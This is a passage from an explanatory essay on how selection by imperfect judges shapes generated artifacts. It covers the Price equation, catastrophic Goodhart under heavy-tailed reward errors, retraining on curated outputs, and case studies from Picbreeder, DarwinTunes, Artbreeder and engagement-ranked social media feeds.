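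In the matrix, $V_S$ and $V_E$ are the variances of substance and appeal among the variants the generator offers, and $C$ is the covariance of the two traits. The vector, called the selection gradient, describes how strongly the picks favour each trait. If the traits are normally distributed, the equation is also exact when each variant's share is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta_S S + \beta_E E}$, which avoids the negative shares that the linear rule can produce.

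Now take a judge who cares more about substance, with $\beta_S = 0.8$ and $\beta_E = 0.6$, and a generator that varies appeal far more easily, with $V_S = 0.04$ and $V_E = 1$. If the two are uncorrelated, one round gives

$$\Delta \bar S = 0.04 \times 0.8 = 0.032, \qquad \Delta \bar E = 1 \times 0.6 = 0.6$$

Appeal rises about 19 times as much as substance. The judge would have to weight substance 25 times as heavily as appeal for the two to rise at the same rate, and few people value substance that much more. So how easily a quality varies can matter more than how much the judge values it.

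Many generators are probably lopsided in this way. An image program can make a picture more colourful by changing one number, while turning a blob into a convincing face takes many changes that have to fit together. A language model can put almost any answer in a confident tone, but making the answer correct may require knowledge that the model lacks.

The imbalance also makes it easier for selection to lower substance. With these numbers, substance falls when $0.032 + 0.6\,C$ is negative, which happens at any correlation below about −0.27. If the generator varied both traits equally, selection by this judge would not lower substance at any correlation.

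### When a few errors are enormous

Many real quantities have *heavy tails*, meaning that very large values are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. If the errors in a judge's score have heavier tails than substance does, selecting only the highest scores can fail completely.

As a crude example, suppose a judge perceives the substance of 999 artifacts in 1,000 perfectly. The remaining one triggers some quirk that adds between 10 and 1,000 points to its score, regardless of its substance. Compare this judge with the one from the first example, whose score is $0.6S + 0.8E$ with substance and appeal independent:

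| Artifacts to choose from | Winner's substance, bell-curve errors | Winner's substance, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.94 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.31 | 0.00 |

With 15 or 100 artifacts, the judge with the quirk is clearly better. With 10,000, about ten artifacts trigger the quirk, and the one with the largest error nearly always wins, though it has no more substance than an artifact picked at random. Someone who tested the judges only on small searches would therefore choose the wrong one for a large search.

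Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result. They write the score as true value $V$ plus an independent error $X$, and keep only what scores at least $t$. If $X$ has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than usual) and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[\,V \mid X + V \ge t\,] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

In the limit of ever harder selection, the selected items are no more valuable on average than unselected ones, a result called catastrophic Goodhart. A very large sum of two heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one enormous quantity rather than two fairly large ones. Here, only the error has a heavy enough tail to produce the enormous quantity. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, harder selection raises the average value without bound.

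The penalty that RLHF uses to keep a language model close to its starting point does not prevent this failure. Kwa and colleagues show that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model. These policies make a few outputs with extremely high reward slightly more likely, which adds only a tiny penalty.

Hard selection can also do harm, according to El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. As a rough guide, they suggest keeping no smaller a fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and goal over all candidates. Even with a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping about half the candidates.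 Keeping only the best of 15 would require a correlation of about 0.998.

It is unclear how often judges have errors like this. Enormous errors should be less likely in people, whose responses have a ceiling, as the gull chicks' pecking did, than in a model whose scores have no upper limit. But the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seem to have light tails. They used one of the models to score 16,000 texts from a chatbot, and the scores looked roughly like a bell curve. They also searched for texts with scores extreme enough to cause the catastrophic result and found none, although no search can cover every possible text.

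Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are independent of substance, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. In one of their examples, a judge makes large errors on artifacts within one standard deviation of average substance and none on the rest. Selecting only the highest-scoring artifacts then picks almost entirely from that group, because only its members can score much higher than they deserve. The winners' average substance stays within one standard deviation of the overall average, however selective the judge becomes.

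### Retraining on the outputs people pick

Picks can also shape a generator by becoming its training data. The image service Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user can enlarge a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, so a developer who trains a new model on them is training it on people's choices. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out what happens when this process repeats.

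Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability density with which generation $t$ of the model produces output $x$. The model produces $K$ outputs independently, and a person picks one. The chance of picking an output is proportional to its weight $w(x) = e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is its reward. This extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to larger sets. The next generation learns to reproduce the picks, and the theory assumes that it does so perfectly.

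For $x$ to be the pick, it has to appear in one of the $K$ places and then win against the other $K-1$ outputs. Averaging over what those others might be gives the update

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{K\,w(x)}{w(x) + w(x_1) + \dots + w(x_{K-1})}\right]$$

The factor after $p_t(x)$ is always less than $K$, so with a menu of four, no output can become even four times as common in one generation. As $K$ grows, the sum in the denominator approaches $K$ times its average, and the update becomes

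$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{w(x)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The average of $w$ in the next generation is then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} = \mathbb{E}[w] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

So the average rises whenever outputs differ in reward, and faster when they differ more. For menus of any size, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the gain is at least $\frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}(w)/e^{r_*}$, assuming there is a highest reward $r_*$ that the first model can reach. Over many generations the average approaches this ceiling and the variance vanishes, because the average can approach the maximum only if nearly all outputs are close to it.

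Repeated selection can turn a mild preference into near uniformity. Suppose that 10% of a model's pictures are gaudy and that people prefer a gaudy picture to a plain one two times out of three. If they choose from large menus, the odds that a picture is gaudy double in each generation. The gaudy share reaches 78% after five generations and over 99% after ten, even though people would still choose the plain picture in a third of direct comparisons.

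After $t$ generations with large menus, $p_t(x)$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$. RLHF with a penalty of strength $\tau = 1/t$ gives the same distribution. People who only share their favourite pictures can therefore have much the same effect on later models as a company that deliberately trains on preferences, and the effective penalty weakens with each generation. In this theory, retraining only changes how common the first model's outputs are, so it cannot produce anything better than those outputs, whereas a search that mutates its picks can.

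Ferbach and colleagues also consider adding real data in every generation. If curated outputs and real data are mixed in the ratio $\lambda$ to 1, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,p_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,(\text{the picks from } p_t)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of the real data. If half of the data is real in the gaudy example, and 10% of the real pictures are gaudy, the gaudy share settles at 25%. At that point, 40% of the picks are gaudy, and the average of 40% and 10% is 25% again. The general results have the same form: the average reward ends up higher than at the start, and the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data. The proof of the second result requires curated outputs to make up less than $1/K$ of the data, or a quarter for menus of four.

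One experiment tested repeated selection on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using an image classifier in place of a human judge. In each generation, the model produced 50,000 images and was retrained on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, nearly all the images showed aeroplanes within ten generations. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it found most likely, some classes still became much more common than others, although the reward was not designed to favour any of them. Adding two parts real data to each part curated data kept the classes roughly equal, and the reward still rose before levelling off.

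But real data pulls the model back towards the original distribution, so it slows not only gains in appeal but also any gains in substance that people's picks would have produced.

### Judges who get bored

The judges so far have had fixed tastes, but people get used to things. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that liking depends on *arousal potential*, which is how much a stimulus arouses people through its intensity, its meaning, and properties such as novelty and complexity. As arousal potential increases, liking rises and then falls in an upside-down U, with dull things at the low end and overwhelming things at the high end.

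If the judge's responses stayed fixed, this curve would limit exaggeration. Once artifacts reached the top of the curve, stronger ones would not be picked more often, so the selection gradient for arousal would be zero. But habituation shifts the top toward stronger stimuli. Suppose a judge likes an arousal of 5 best, and each period of exposure lowers the arousal any given style produces by 1 point. To stay at the judge's favorite level, an artifact needs a strength of 5 in the first period, 6 in the second and 7 in the third, so selection for stronger stimuli never stops.

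*Aesthetic Evolution* (Martindale, 1986) builds a theory of art history on this idea. Artists have many aims, most of which vary from one artist to the next, but pressure for novelty always pushes in the same direction. Paintings have practical limits on size and symphonies on loudness, so over the centuries the pressure falls mostly on novelty, incongruity and complexity. Martindale suggests that peak shift keeps the change gradual, because audiences prefer works slightly more extreme than the ones they know to works far more extreme.

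The theory also predicts that strangeness rises and falls in a cycle. Within a style, artists find fresh combinations by thinking in a looser, more dreamlike way, so their images get stranger. When this becomes too difficult, they change the rules, and the strangeness drops for a while because even obvious ideas are new under the new rules. Nineteenth-century French poets followed a rule that "like" had to join things that were alike in some way. Around 1900, poets dropped the rule, and Paul Éluard could later write that the earth is blue like an orange. This took little imagination, since "blue" readily brings "orange" to mind.

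Martindale tested these predictions by computer, which was unusual for literary history at the time. One study sampled several hundred thousand words from 109 British poets and counted dreamlike vocabulary using a dictionary of 3,647 words. Other studies covered French poetry, short stories and popular song lyrics, and Martindale reports that all of them supported the theory. In a sympathetic review, *The Aesthetic Legacy of Evolution*, Kozbelt (2021) describes abundant evidence that arousal potential increases over time and regrets that other researchers have neglected the theory.

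These results call for caution because Martindale carried out most of the tests and the theory can accommodate most exceptions. Egyptian painting changed very slowly, supposedly because much of it was sealed in tombs where nobody could tire of it. Women's clothing became simpler over several centuries, but Martindale counts the wearer as part of the stimulus, and simpler clothes reveal more of her. In the theory, social chaos, censorship or a shortage of talent can also reverse the trend. Each explanation may be right, but together they make it hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

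The evidence on boredom is mixed. *Visual exploration in adults* (Gustafsson, Francoeur and colleagues, 2021) found that people explored new pictures more than very familiar ones. But participants in a museum study, *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* (2015), rated artworks they had seen once before as slightly more beautiful than new ones (3.9 against 3.8). A single earlier viewing is a weak test of boredom. *Berlyne Revisited* (2016) lists several rivals to Berlyne's theory, including proposals that people prefer what they have often seen, what is typical of its kind, or what is easy to process.

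Part of the conflict may come from how researchers run the experiments. According to *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (2026), ratings tend to fall when people judge the same images repeatedly, while liking tends to grow when people first see the images without judging them and rate them later. A judge in a selection loop rates one screen after another, which is closer to repeated judging. Boredom may therefore be stronger in these loops than when people see pictures in everyday life.

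Stranger work isn't automatically more appealing either. In the three studies of *Uncertainty as a Gateway to Beauty* (2026), people liked art less when it left them more uncertain, but working out a meaning for it could turn that uncertainty into a source of pleasure. This counts against the idea that selection simply favors ever more novel work, and it suggests that people who choose quickly may undervalue difficult work.

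The trend Martindale describes, if it is real, is a trend in stimulation. Kozbelt notes that arousal potential has little directly to do with eminence or achievement, and asks why a pioneer such as Giotto keeps his reputation after later painters surpassed him in realism. He may keep it because of the story historians tell about him or because of something lasting in the pictures, and measuring novelty can't show which.

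### When selection does raise substance

In the two-trait equation, substance rises in a round when

$$\beta_S V_S + \beta_E C > 0$$

A judge who can't perceive substance has $\beta_S = 0$. Selection by that judge can still raise substance if appeal and substance are positively correlated, as when clear writing is both more pleasant to read and easier to check. But the gain then depends entirely on the correlation, and the judge won't notice if it reverses.

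When the judge can perceive some substance, improving the generator may help more than improving the judge. In the earlier example, doubling the judge's weight on substance would raise the gain per round from 0.032 to 0.064. Increasing the standard deviation of substance among the variants from 0.2 to 0.5 would raise it to 0.2, because the gain depends on the variance. A musician choosing among 15 competent arrangements can gain more from the choice than an equally discerning musician choosing among 15 random tunes with different amounts of reverb.

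Hard selection also requires errors that are independent of substance and have light tails. If the error distribution is unknown, gentler selection is safer, because in the table of rare huge errors the best of 100 had far more substance than the best of 10,000. Selection over many rounds also requires a continuing supply of variants that differ in substance, and retraining only on the picks tends to use up that supply.

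These conditions can hold at the start of a search and fail later. Among random smears, a change that produces a recognisable shape probably raises both appeal and substance, so $C$ starts out positive. Selection spreads these changes first, and once nearly every variant has them, they no longer make variants differ. The remaining differences more often improve one quality at the expense of the other. A judge who saw real progress in the first ten rounds may therefore trust the same method in the next ten, even though it has started to reduce substance.

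## What happened when people bred images and music by choosing what they liked?

So far, only algebra supports the claim that a judge can see real progress in the first ten rounds and then keep trusting a method that has stopped working. People have been breeding pictures by picking their favourites since the 1980s, and later bred music the same way, so there is a record to compare with the algebra.

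### Biomorphs and Sims's images

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that draws small branching figures from nine numbers, which act as genes. Users bred the figures much as people later bred pictures on Picbreeder, except that all the figures on each new screen came from a single parent. Dawkins called them biomorphs because many came to look like insects and other living things. He wanted to show how much selection can build out of small random changes, and he used people's taste as a convenient stand-in for survival.

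Karl Sims published a much richer version in 1991. A mathematical formula gave every point in a picture its colour, and a mutation could change any part of the formula. The formulas could include ready-made effects such as blurs and gradients. According to Secretan and colleagues, such effects produce appealing pictures sooner but also bias the search towards certain kinds of picture. In a 1993 museum exhibit by Sims, visitors stood in front of the screens showing pictures they liked, and those pictures became the parents of the next set.

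In *Aesthetic Selection and the Stochastic Basis of Art*, Dorin (2013) remarks that interactive evolution is much more like breeding pigeons than like making art. He also points out that selecting things by eye is old and easy. About 3 million years ago, an australopithecine picked up a river pebble that looks like a face. Improving a shape that already suggests something is harder, and few people can imagine a new picture and draw it on a blank page. In interactive evolution people only have to select, so anyone can do it, but the generator has to do the rest.

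Someone who picks one picture out of 15 gives the program at most $\log_2 15 \approx 3.9$ bits of information. Twenty rounds, about as many as most people will sit through, supply at most about 78 bits, while a full-colour picture of 500 by 400 pixels contains 4.8 million bits.

### Tired judges and slow crowds

Engineers who use evolution to design cars or circuits can run thousands of generations with large populations, because a formula scores the candidates. People score them orders of magnitude more slowly, and they get bored and inconsistent. Many program designers therefore consider more than 16 candidates on a screen too taxing. Dorin thinks designers are sometimes too cautious. His program for breeding animated microorganisms can show hundreds of miniatures at once, and he found them easy to scan. He adds that users will soon get frustrated if the candidates are not consistently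 worth looking at.

Whether sharing the work among many people helps depends on how they share it. The Living Image Project, a website that opened in 2006, replaced its pictures with a new generation after every 300 votes. Secretan and colleagues report that it collected 8,346 votes in 14 months and produced 25 generations, little more than one person manages in a sitting. The voters also had no way to coordinate, so if half wanted a face and the other half a landscape, the winner could be a picture that pleased neither group.

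Galanter (2009), in *Truth to Process*, described a general disappointment with evolutionary art after about 20 years. Galanter (2010) asked, "frankly, why isn't it better?" He blamed two technical problems. The first is the lack of a formula for beauty, which means the process still depends on a human, who is slow and gets tired. The second is the way programs encode their pictures, which he thinks makes the output of any one system look alike.

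Galanter illustrates the second problem with a program that draws insects. If its genes set only the size of the head and the length of the legs, every insect will have six legs. Letting the number of legs vary adds spiders and centipedes, but the program will never draw a bird without a gene for wings. Genes that build a drawing machine could in theory lead to almost any picture. Galanter would also like genes to build machines that build other machines, as DNA does through proteins and cells, but he knew of no art program that worked this way.

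He also criticizes art theory on the grounds that artists usually decide roughly what they want and then design a system to produce it, which rules out most surprises in advance. This seems right about many of the early programs. If so, better judges could not have fixed the problem, because nobody can select a picture that the generator never produces.

Galanter hoped that psychology and neuroscience would eventually supply an automatic score for beauty, which would make very large searches possible. This hope is riskier because a formula for beauty is likely to have flaws, and in the examples of rare huge errors, a flawed judge did well when choosing among a few options but failed when choosing among many.

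### Imitating people's choices

Ekárt, Joó and colleagues (2012), in *Modelling the underlying principles of human aesthetic preference in evolutionary art*, put an evolutionary art program on the web, where 137 people used it in 498 sessions. The program showed 16 greyscale pictures, and the user picked the best two. The next screen showed those two, 13 of their offspring and one new random picture. After at least 25 rounds, users could let the program continue without them.

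The program used four existing measures of beauty to choose on a user's behalf. One checks whether changes in brightness across the picture follow a bell curve, as they do in many works of fine art. Two compare the picture's complexity with that of its formula, and so favour rich pictures from short formulas. The fourth compares the variety of tones within each quarter of the picture with the variety in the whole. For each user, the program found the pair of measures that best fitted the user's picks so far. It then used that pair to select pictures for 16 generations from a new random start, and asked the user to rate the result.

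Very few users were really satisfied. The main cause of their dissatisfaction was one of the program's building blocks, a pattern of random static. Static scores highest or joint highest of all 16 building blocks on three of the four measures, and fourth highest on the other. It appeared in only 40 of the pictures people submitted as favourites, but 320 times in the automatic ones. It dominated nearly two thirds of the automatic pictures that users disliked.

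People had ignored the static, and the measures could not capture this. The measures seemed to match people's taste while people were choosing, but using the measures to choose produced something nobody had wanted. One user disliked the automatically produced picture even though it scored better on both chosen measures than the picture the user had bred by hand.

When Ekárt and colleagues removed the static, which was the worst flaw, the result improved from a failure to a mediocre imitation. In 24 more sessions, ten users were neutral about it, eight liked it to some degree and six did not.

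The measures may never have matched anyone's taste very closely. In the four sessions that Ekárt and colleagues analysed in detail, the users' picks agreed with the best-fitting pair of measures about 80% of the time. But a pick counted as agreeing unless a previous pick was at least as good on both measures and better on one. If the two measures were unrelated and the user clicked at random, a new pick would still agree about 61% of the time. Choosing the best of six pairs afterwards raises that figure further.

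### What people's eyes select

In *A Gaze-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm to Study Aesthetic Evaluation of Visual Symmetry*, Makin, Bertamini and colleagues (2016) selected patterns by where people looked rather than by deliberate clicks. Each pattern had 12 grey dots, and one gene set how far the dots strayed from a perfectly symmetrical arrangement. Four patterns appeared at a time, for about five seconds, while an eye tracker recorded which ones held the viewer's gaze. Those patterns were the most likely to become parents. One run lasted 20 generations, or about eight minutes.

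The 54 participants formed three equal groups, which saw the same kind of patterns under different instructions:

| Instruction | What happened to symmetry |
|---|---|
| Look for the most symmetrical pattern | Rose strongly |
| Look for the pattern you like most | Rose, but less far |
| None, except to pay attention to the screen | No change on average |

The group with no instructions did not differ from a simulation with no viewer. About a third of the people in this group pushed the patterns towards symmetry, and about as many pushed them towards disorder. In the group looking for patterns they liked, 17 of 18 people moved towards symmetry. So the result depended on what people were trying to do, and gaze alone had no consistent effect, at least for rather dull arrangements of dots. Makin and colleagues think that more striking patterns might have attracted people's eyes without any instruction.

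Both groups that moved towards symmetry reached their limit by about the tenth generation and stayed there. Makin and colleagues looked for a swing back towards disorder, which would suggest that people had tired of symmetry, and found none. This is only weak evidence against Martindale's theory that boredom drives artistic change, because eight minutes is very short compared with the history of art. But it does suggest that boredom will not quickly stop a loop once it produces something people like.

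People who looked for what they liked also stopped at less symmetrical patterns than the other group did. They used the same program and could have gone further, so perhaps they preferred slightly imperfect patterns or at least did not mind them. For this feature and these viewers, there was no runaway exaggeration. But symmetry, unlike size and brightness, has a natural end point, because nothing can be more than perfectly symmetrical.

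### DarwinTunes

Music levelled off for a different reason. In 2012, the bioinformatician Robert MacCallum, the evolutionary biologist Armand Leroi and colleagues reported on DarwinTunes, a website that bred short loops of sound. Listeners rated the loops, and well-rated loops mutated and combined to make new ones. Over 2,513 generations, 6,931 people took part. The loops soon became recognisable as music, with more pleasing chords and rhythms, and then progress slowed.

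To find out why, the researchers used the Price equation in its full form, which adds a second term to the covariance:

$$\Delta \bar T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, T) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\delta]$$

Here $\delta$ is the average difference between a loop's offspring and the loop itself. If offspring are on average as good as their parents, the second term is zero and selection alone determines the outcome. If they are worse, the second term is negative and can cancel the gains from selection. For example, if picking the better loops raises the average rating by 0.2 points, but their offspring are on average 0.2 points worse than they are, the next generation is no better than the last.

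The researchers thought the music stopped improving mainly because loops came to pass on their qualities less faithfully. This is plausible, because a random change is more likely to spoil a good tune than to spoil noise. With more faithful inheritance, the same listeners might have bred music they liked more, so the plateau does not have to mean that they had reached the best music they could appreciate. The ratings recorded only how listeners responded on the day, so we can't tell from them whether people would still have wanted to hear the loops a month later.

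### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, the site with 15 pictures on a screen, dealt with fatigue by letting people continue each other's work. Users published the pictures they liked enough, and anyone else could then *branch* one, which meant starting a new search from a copy. Users didn't have to vote or compromise on what to breed. For example, a user who thought someone else's alien face resembled a car could branch it and breed it to look more like one.

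Secretan and colleagues describe the effect in the site's first three years, when users published more than 7,500 pictures. Sessions averaged about 20 generations, no longer than in other systems. But 88% of the pictures had branched from another one, and the average picture had about 151 generations behind it, counting all its ancestors' sessions. In one example, a user took 40 generations to get from random shapes to a landscape with a shoreline and a skyline. Starting from that landscape, the next one took 14.

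The way the site encoded pictures also helped. Its compositional pattern-producing networks combine simple functions of a point's position, such as sine waves, which produce repetition, and bell curves, which produce symmetry. A bell curve such as $e^{-x^2}$ has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so anything the network builds from it alone is the same on the left and the right. The networks started small, and mutations occasionally added a function or a connection, so later users inherited what earlier users had found and could add to it.

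To test whether the networks could produce interesting pictures without people, Secretan and colleagues grew networks for similar numbers of generations with random picks. The results were pleasant patterns with more structure than static, but they did not look like anything. The recognisable faces, animals and planets therefore depended on people's choices.

The ratings do not show that more generations produced better pictures, though. The correlation between a picture's total generations and its average rating was 0.088, so one accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. Secretan and colleagues compare this to the Mona Lisa, which people still admire as much as later art. Another possible explanation is that the average picture had only 1.4 ratings, and an average of one or two opinions is mostly noise.

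A few people did much of the choosing, while most visitors only looked around. Ten people, about 2% of the registered users, published more than half of the top-rated pictures, and one person published over 2,500.

### Evidence of depth in Picbreeder's lineages

The main evidence for depth is how the pictures came about and how their networks work inside. Woolley and Stanley describe an attempt to evolve some of the best pictures again with the same algorithm Picbreeder used, but with a formula that rewarded candidates for resembling the target. People had reached a picture of a skull in 74 generations, but twenty automatic runs of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it.

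A picture's ancestors often look nothing like it, so selecting for resemblance to it would eliminate them. For example, a picture called "Spotlight Casting Shadow" descends from one of a doorknob with a keyhole. Its own descendant 35 generations later shows the silhouette of a standing man.

The gap between 74 and 600,000 generations makes the comparison look more lopsided than it is. The users were not trying to make a skull. They recognised one when it appeared, and if they had found a teapot instead, the teapot would now be the famous example. The automatic runs had to hit a target that someone had chosen afterwards. Their failure is therefore good evidence of the danger of scoring resemblance, but weaker evidence about people's ability to reach a picture they have in mind.

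Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, asked whether the networks behind the pictures had become easier to improve. They changed one connection at a time in the networks for "Spotlight Casting Shadow" and the 12 pictures that users had branched most often, and recorded how each picture changed. In the spotlight picture, some connections changed only the object, some only its shadow and some only the light. Others made the object and its shadow grow together, as they would in reality. All 13 networks had some connections with sensible, separate effects like these.

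This is surprising, because the users never saw the networks. Huizinga and colleagues suggest that users selected for this structure indirectly. A user who branches a picture will publish the result only if something interesting has changed. If every mutation scrambles the picture, the user gives up and the lineage ends. Lineages in which a single mutation can widen a whole mouth or enlarge a whole keyhole leave more descendants. Many later, very different faces inherited a rough face pattern from one early picture of a ghostly face.

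The statistical evidence is much weaker than the examples. Across all 9,585 networks, Huizinga and colleagues measured how far each network divides into separate modules and how far it forms a hierarchy, with a few parts influencing many others. Both measures were slightly higher than in networks grown at random. But their correlations with the number of direct descendants were only 0.026 and 0.037, so each measure accounts for around a tenth of 1% of the variation in that number, or less. The 12 most branched pictures are also the ones most likely to have the structure, if it helps at all. The labels also depended on judgement, although paid workers who did not know the hypothesis labelled one of the networks in much the same way.

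Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared the skull's network with another that draws the same skull. To make the second network, they rearranged the original into regular layers, kept that layout, and replaced the connection strengths with random numbers. They trained it by gradient descent, the standard method in machine learning, which repeatedly adjusts all the connections a little to reduce the error. The network easily learned to copy the picture, which shows that the skull is a hard target only for some kinds of search.

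The two networks were very different inside. Each part of such a network computes a value for every point in the image, so its output forms a picture. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right halves of these pictures matched from the early layers on, and some parts corresponded to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. In the trained network, almost all the pictures before the final layer were irregular patchworks. Changing one connection in the Picbreeder network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while the same kind of change in the trained network distorted the skull in ways that had no apparent meaning.

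Kumar and colleagues examined three pictures in this way and found similar results for all three, but the comparison changes several things at once. The Picbreeder network grew from a small one through random mutations, produced many different pictures along the way, and was selected by people. The trained network had a fixed size and was trained toward a single goal from the start. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the neat structure came from people's taste. It would help to grow networks in the same way with a different judge, as in the rebuilt Picbreeder where AI models pick the pictures.

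A tidy network improves the supply of variants, since more of the skull's offspring differ in ways that a person might care about. It does not make the skull itself a picture that someone will value more after a month on the wall. In the two-trait equation, the better supply would raise the variance of substance, and the size of that variance limits how much even a good judge can achieve.

### Artbreeder's remix parties

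Artbreeder is a later website where people also build on each other's pictures, but with large image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which are trained on huge collections of existing images. Since April 2024, it has held a daily "remix party", in which the site posts one picture and participants combine it, or anything others have made from it, with further pictures and written prompts. In *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) collected 130,882 images from 368 of these parties. They used half the parties to train a model of what a typical image looks like, and analysed what became of the images in the other half.

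An image counted as novel if the model found it improbable, and as complex if a program divided it into many segments. Neither measure says whether an image is any good, and an incoherent mess can score highly on both. The estimates below show how the number of likes and later remixes changes when one property of an image rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same:

| Property of the image | Likes | Later remixes |
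|---|---|---|
| More novel | +4% | −1% |
| More complex | no clear effect | −7% |
| Less similar to its parent images | −1% | +4% |
| Posted later in the party | −21% | −35% |

People liked novel images slightly more but remixed them slightly less. They also remixed simpler images more. Youngblood and colleagues suggest that simple images are easier to work with, much as hip-hop producers sample plain drum breaks, which is plausible. The effect of simplicity on remixing is clearer than that of novelty, which is tiny, with a 95% interval from about −2% to almost zero. Posting early mattered far more than simplicity or novelty. All the properties together explain only 9% of the variation in remixes.

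The difference between liking and remixing matters more than one might guess from the size of these numbers, because only remixes carry an image's features into the next round. Users could give thousands of likes to a site's strangest pictures while the search moved steadily towards the plainer ones they remixed.

In the paper's table of estimates, images posted later in a party were less novel and less complex, by 0.01 standard deviations in each case. According to the paper's summary, images also became less novel and less complex as lineages got longer, but the table doesn't support this. An image's depth, meaning the number of steps between it and the first picture, had no clear effect on novelty and slightly raised complexity, by 0.009 standard deviations. The distance between an image and its parents did shrink with depth, so later remixers made smaller changes.

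Youngblood and colleagues also found a drift towards stock themes. On a map of the images arranged by similarity, the parties seemed to converge towards clusters of steampunk scenes and alien architecture. They judged this by eye and give no figure for how strong the drift is.

Youngblood and colleagues admit that they cannot tell from their data whether people want steampunk or the generator keeps supplying it. Participants write prompts as well as choosing pictures, and an unusual prompt clearly leads to a more unusual image, so some of the themes must come from people. Some participants may also choose themes because they expect others to like them. The party's instructions are also to keep some aspect of the original, which discourages big jumps.

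One result suggests that the generator may pull images back towards what is typical. An image whose parent is one standard deviation more novel than average is itself only about 0.46 standard deviations more novel, other things being equal. If the same fraction carried over at each step, only about a fifth of the original novelty would remain after two steps and a tenth after three, so images would quickly become more typical unless people kept adding something unusual. This is only a hint, because participants could produce the same pattern by toning down the images they inherit.

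### Why the two sites went different ways

Both sites relied on volunteers who picked whatever interested them, and both let people branch from each other's work, so neither feature explains the difference. The generators and the way pictures inherit from each other are more likely explanations.

Nothing on Picbreeder's first screen looks like a face. Recognisable pictures appear only after the network has developed the structure to draw them, so the eye-catching pictures in early rounds tend to have more structure for later rounds to build on. Stable Diffusion, by contrast, can draw a detailed alien city from a few words, so every candidate already looks polished and recognisable. Users are left choosing between themes and styles, which the generator can easily vary.

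Inheritance differs even more, because a Picbreeder picture passes on its network, so a useful part like the ghostly face can survive for many generations and turn up in very different pictures. On Artbreeder, a remix passes on only an image and perhaps some words, and the generator then draws a new image shaped by its own tendencies. The generator itself did not change over 130,882 images. If people keep copying copies on a photocopier with a slight green tint, the pictures will turn green whichever ones they choose. Psychologists find a similar drift in *iterated learning* experiments, in which each participant learns from the previous one's output, and languages or songs gradually take the form that is easiest to learn or produce.

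Artbreeder's lineages also had less time to develop, because each party starts again from a new picture and late entries get far fewer remixes. Picbreeder kept every published picture available for years.

Some of the contrast may come from what researchers chose to measure. Picbreeder had stock themes too. Its most frequent tags include "Face", "Eye", "Alien", "Creature" and "Ghost". Nobody has looked for hidden structure in Artbreeder's lineages, or measured drift in Picbreeder's lineages with the tools used on Artbreeder. Nobody has asked users of either site which pictures they still cared about later, so we can't judge from the skull's tidy network and the steampunk scenes which site's pictures had more substance.

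Artbreeder's stock themes still seem more likely to come from the generator than from users' taste, and a fairly easy experiment could test this. Picbreeder's researchers ran their generator with random picks and got no faces. If Artbreeder's generator still produced steampunk with random picks and ordinary prompts, users' taste would not be the main cause.

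## What does selection by clicks and viewing time favour?

People on Artbreeder chose which pictures to remix, and they knew that others might build on the result. Someone scrolling through a social media feed also influences what appears later, but mostly without meaning to. The platform records *engagement*, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time, and ranks highest the posts it expects to get the most. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether the user would retweet it, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

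This is a selection loop in which people who make posts take the place of random mutation. They see which posts do well and make more like them, the algorithm ranks the new posts, and the audience reacts again. Nobody asks the audience what was worth their time. On Picbreeder, a click at least meant "show me more like this", whereas someone may pause on a video because it appals them.

### Why longer use need not mean more value

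*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips, so the host refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping that someone would take them away.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees one item after another, and each item tempts the impulsive self with probability $p$, called the content's *moreishness*. A tempted user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The reflective self gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item its interest continues with probability $q$. With every item, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could be doing.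 Once the reflective self has had enough, the user still can't leave until they reach an item that doesn't tempt the impulsive self.

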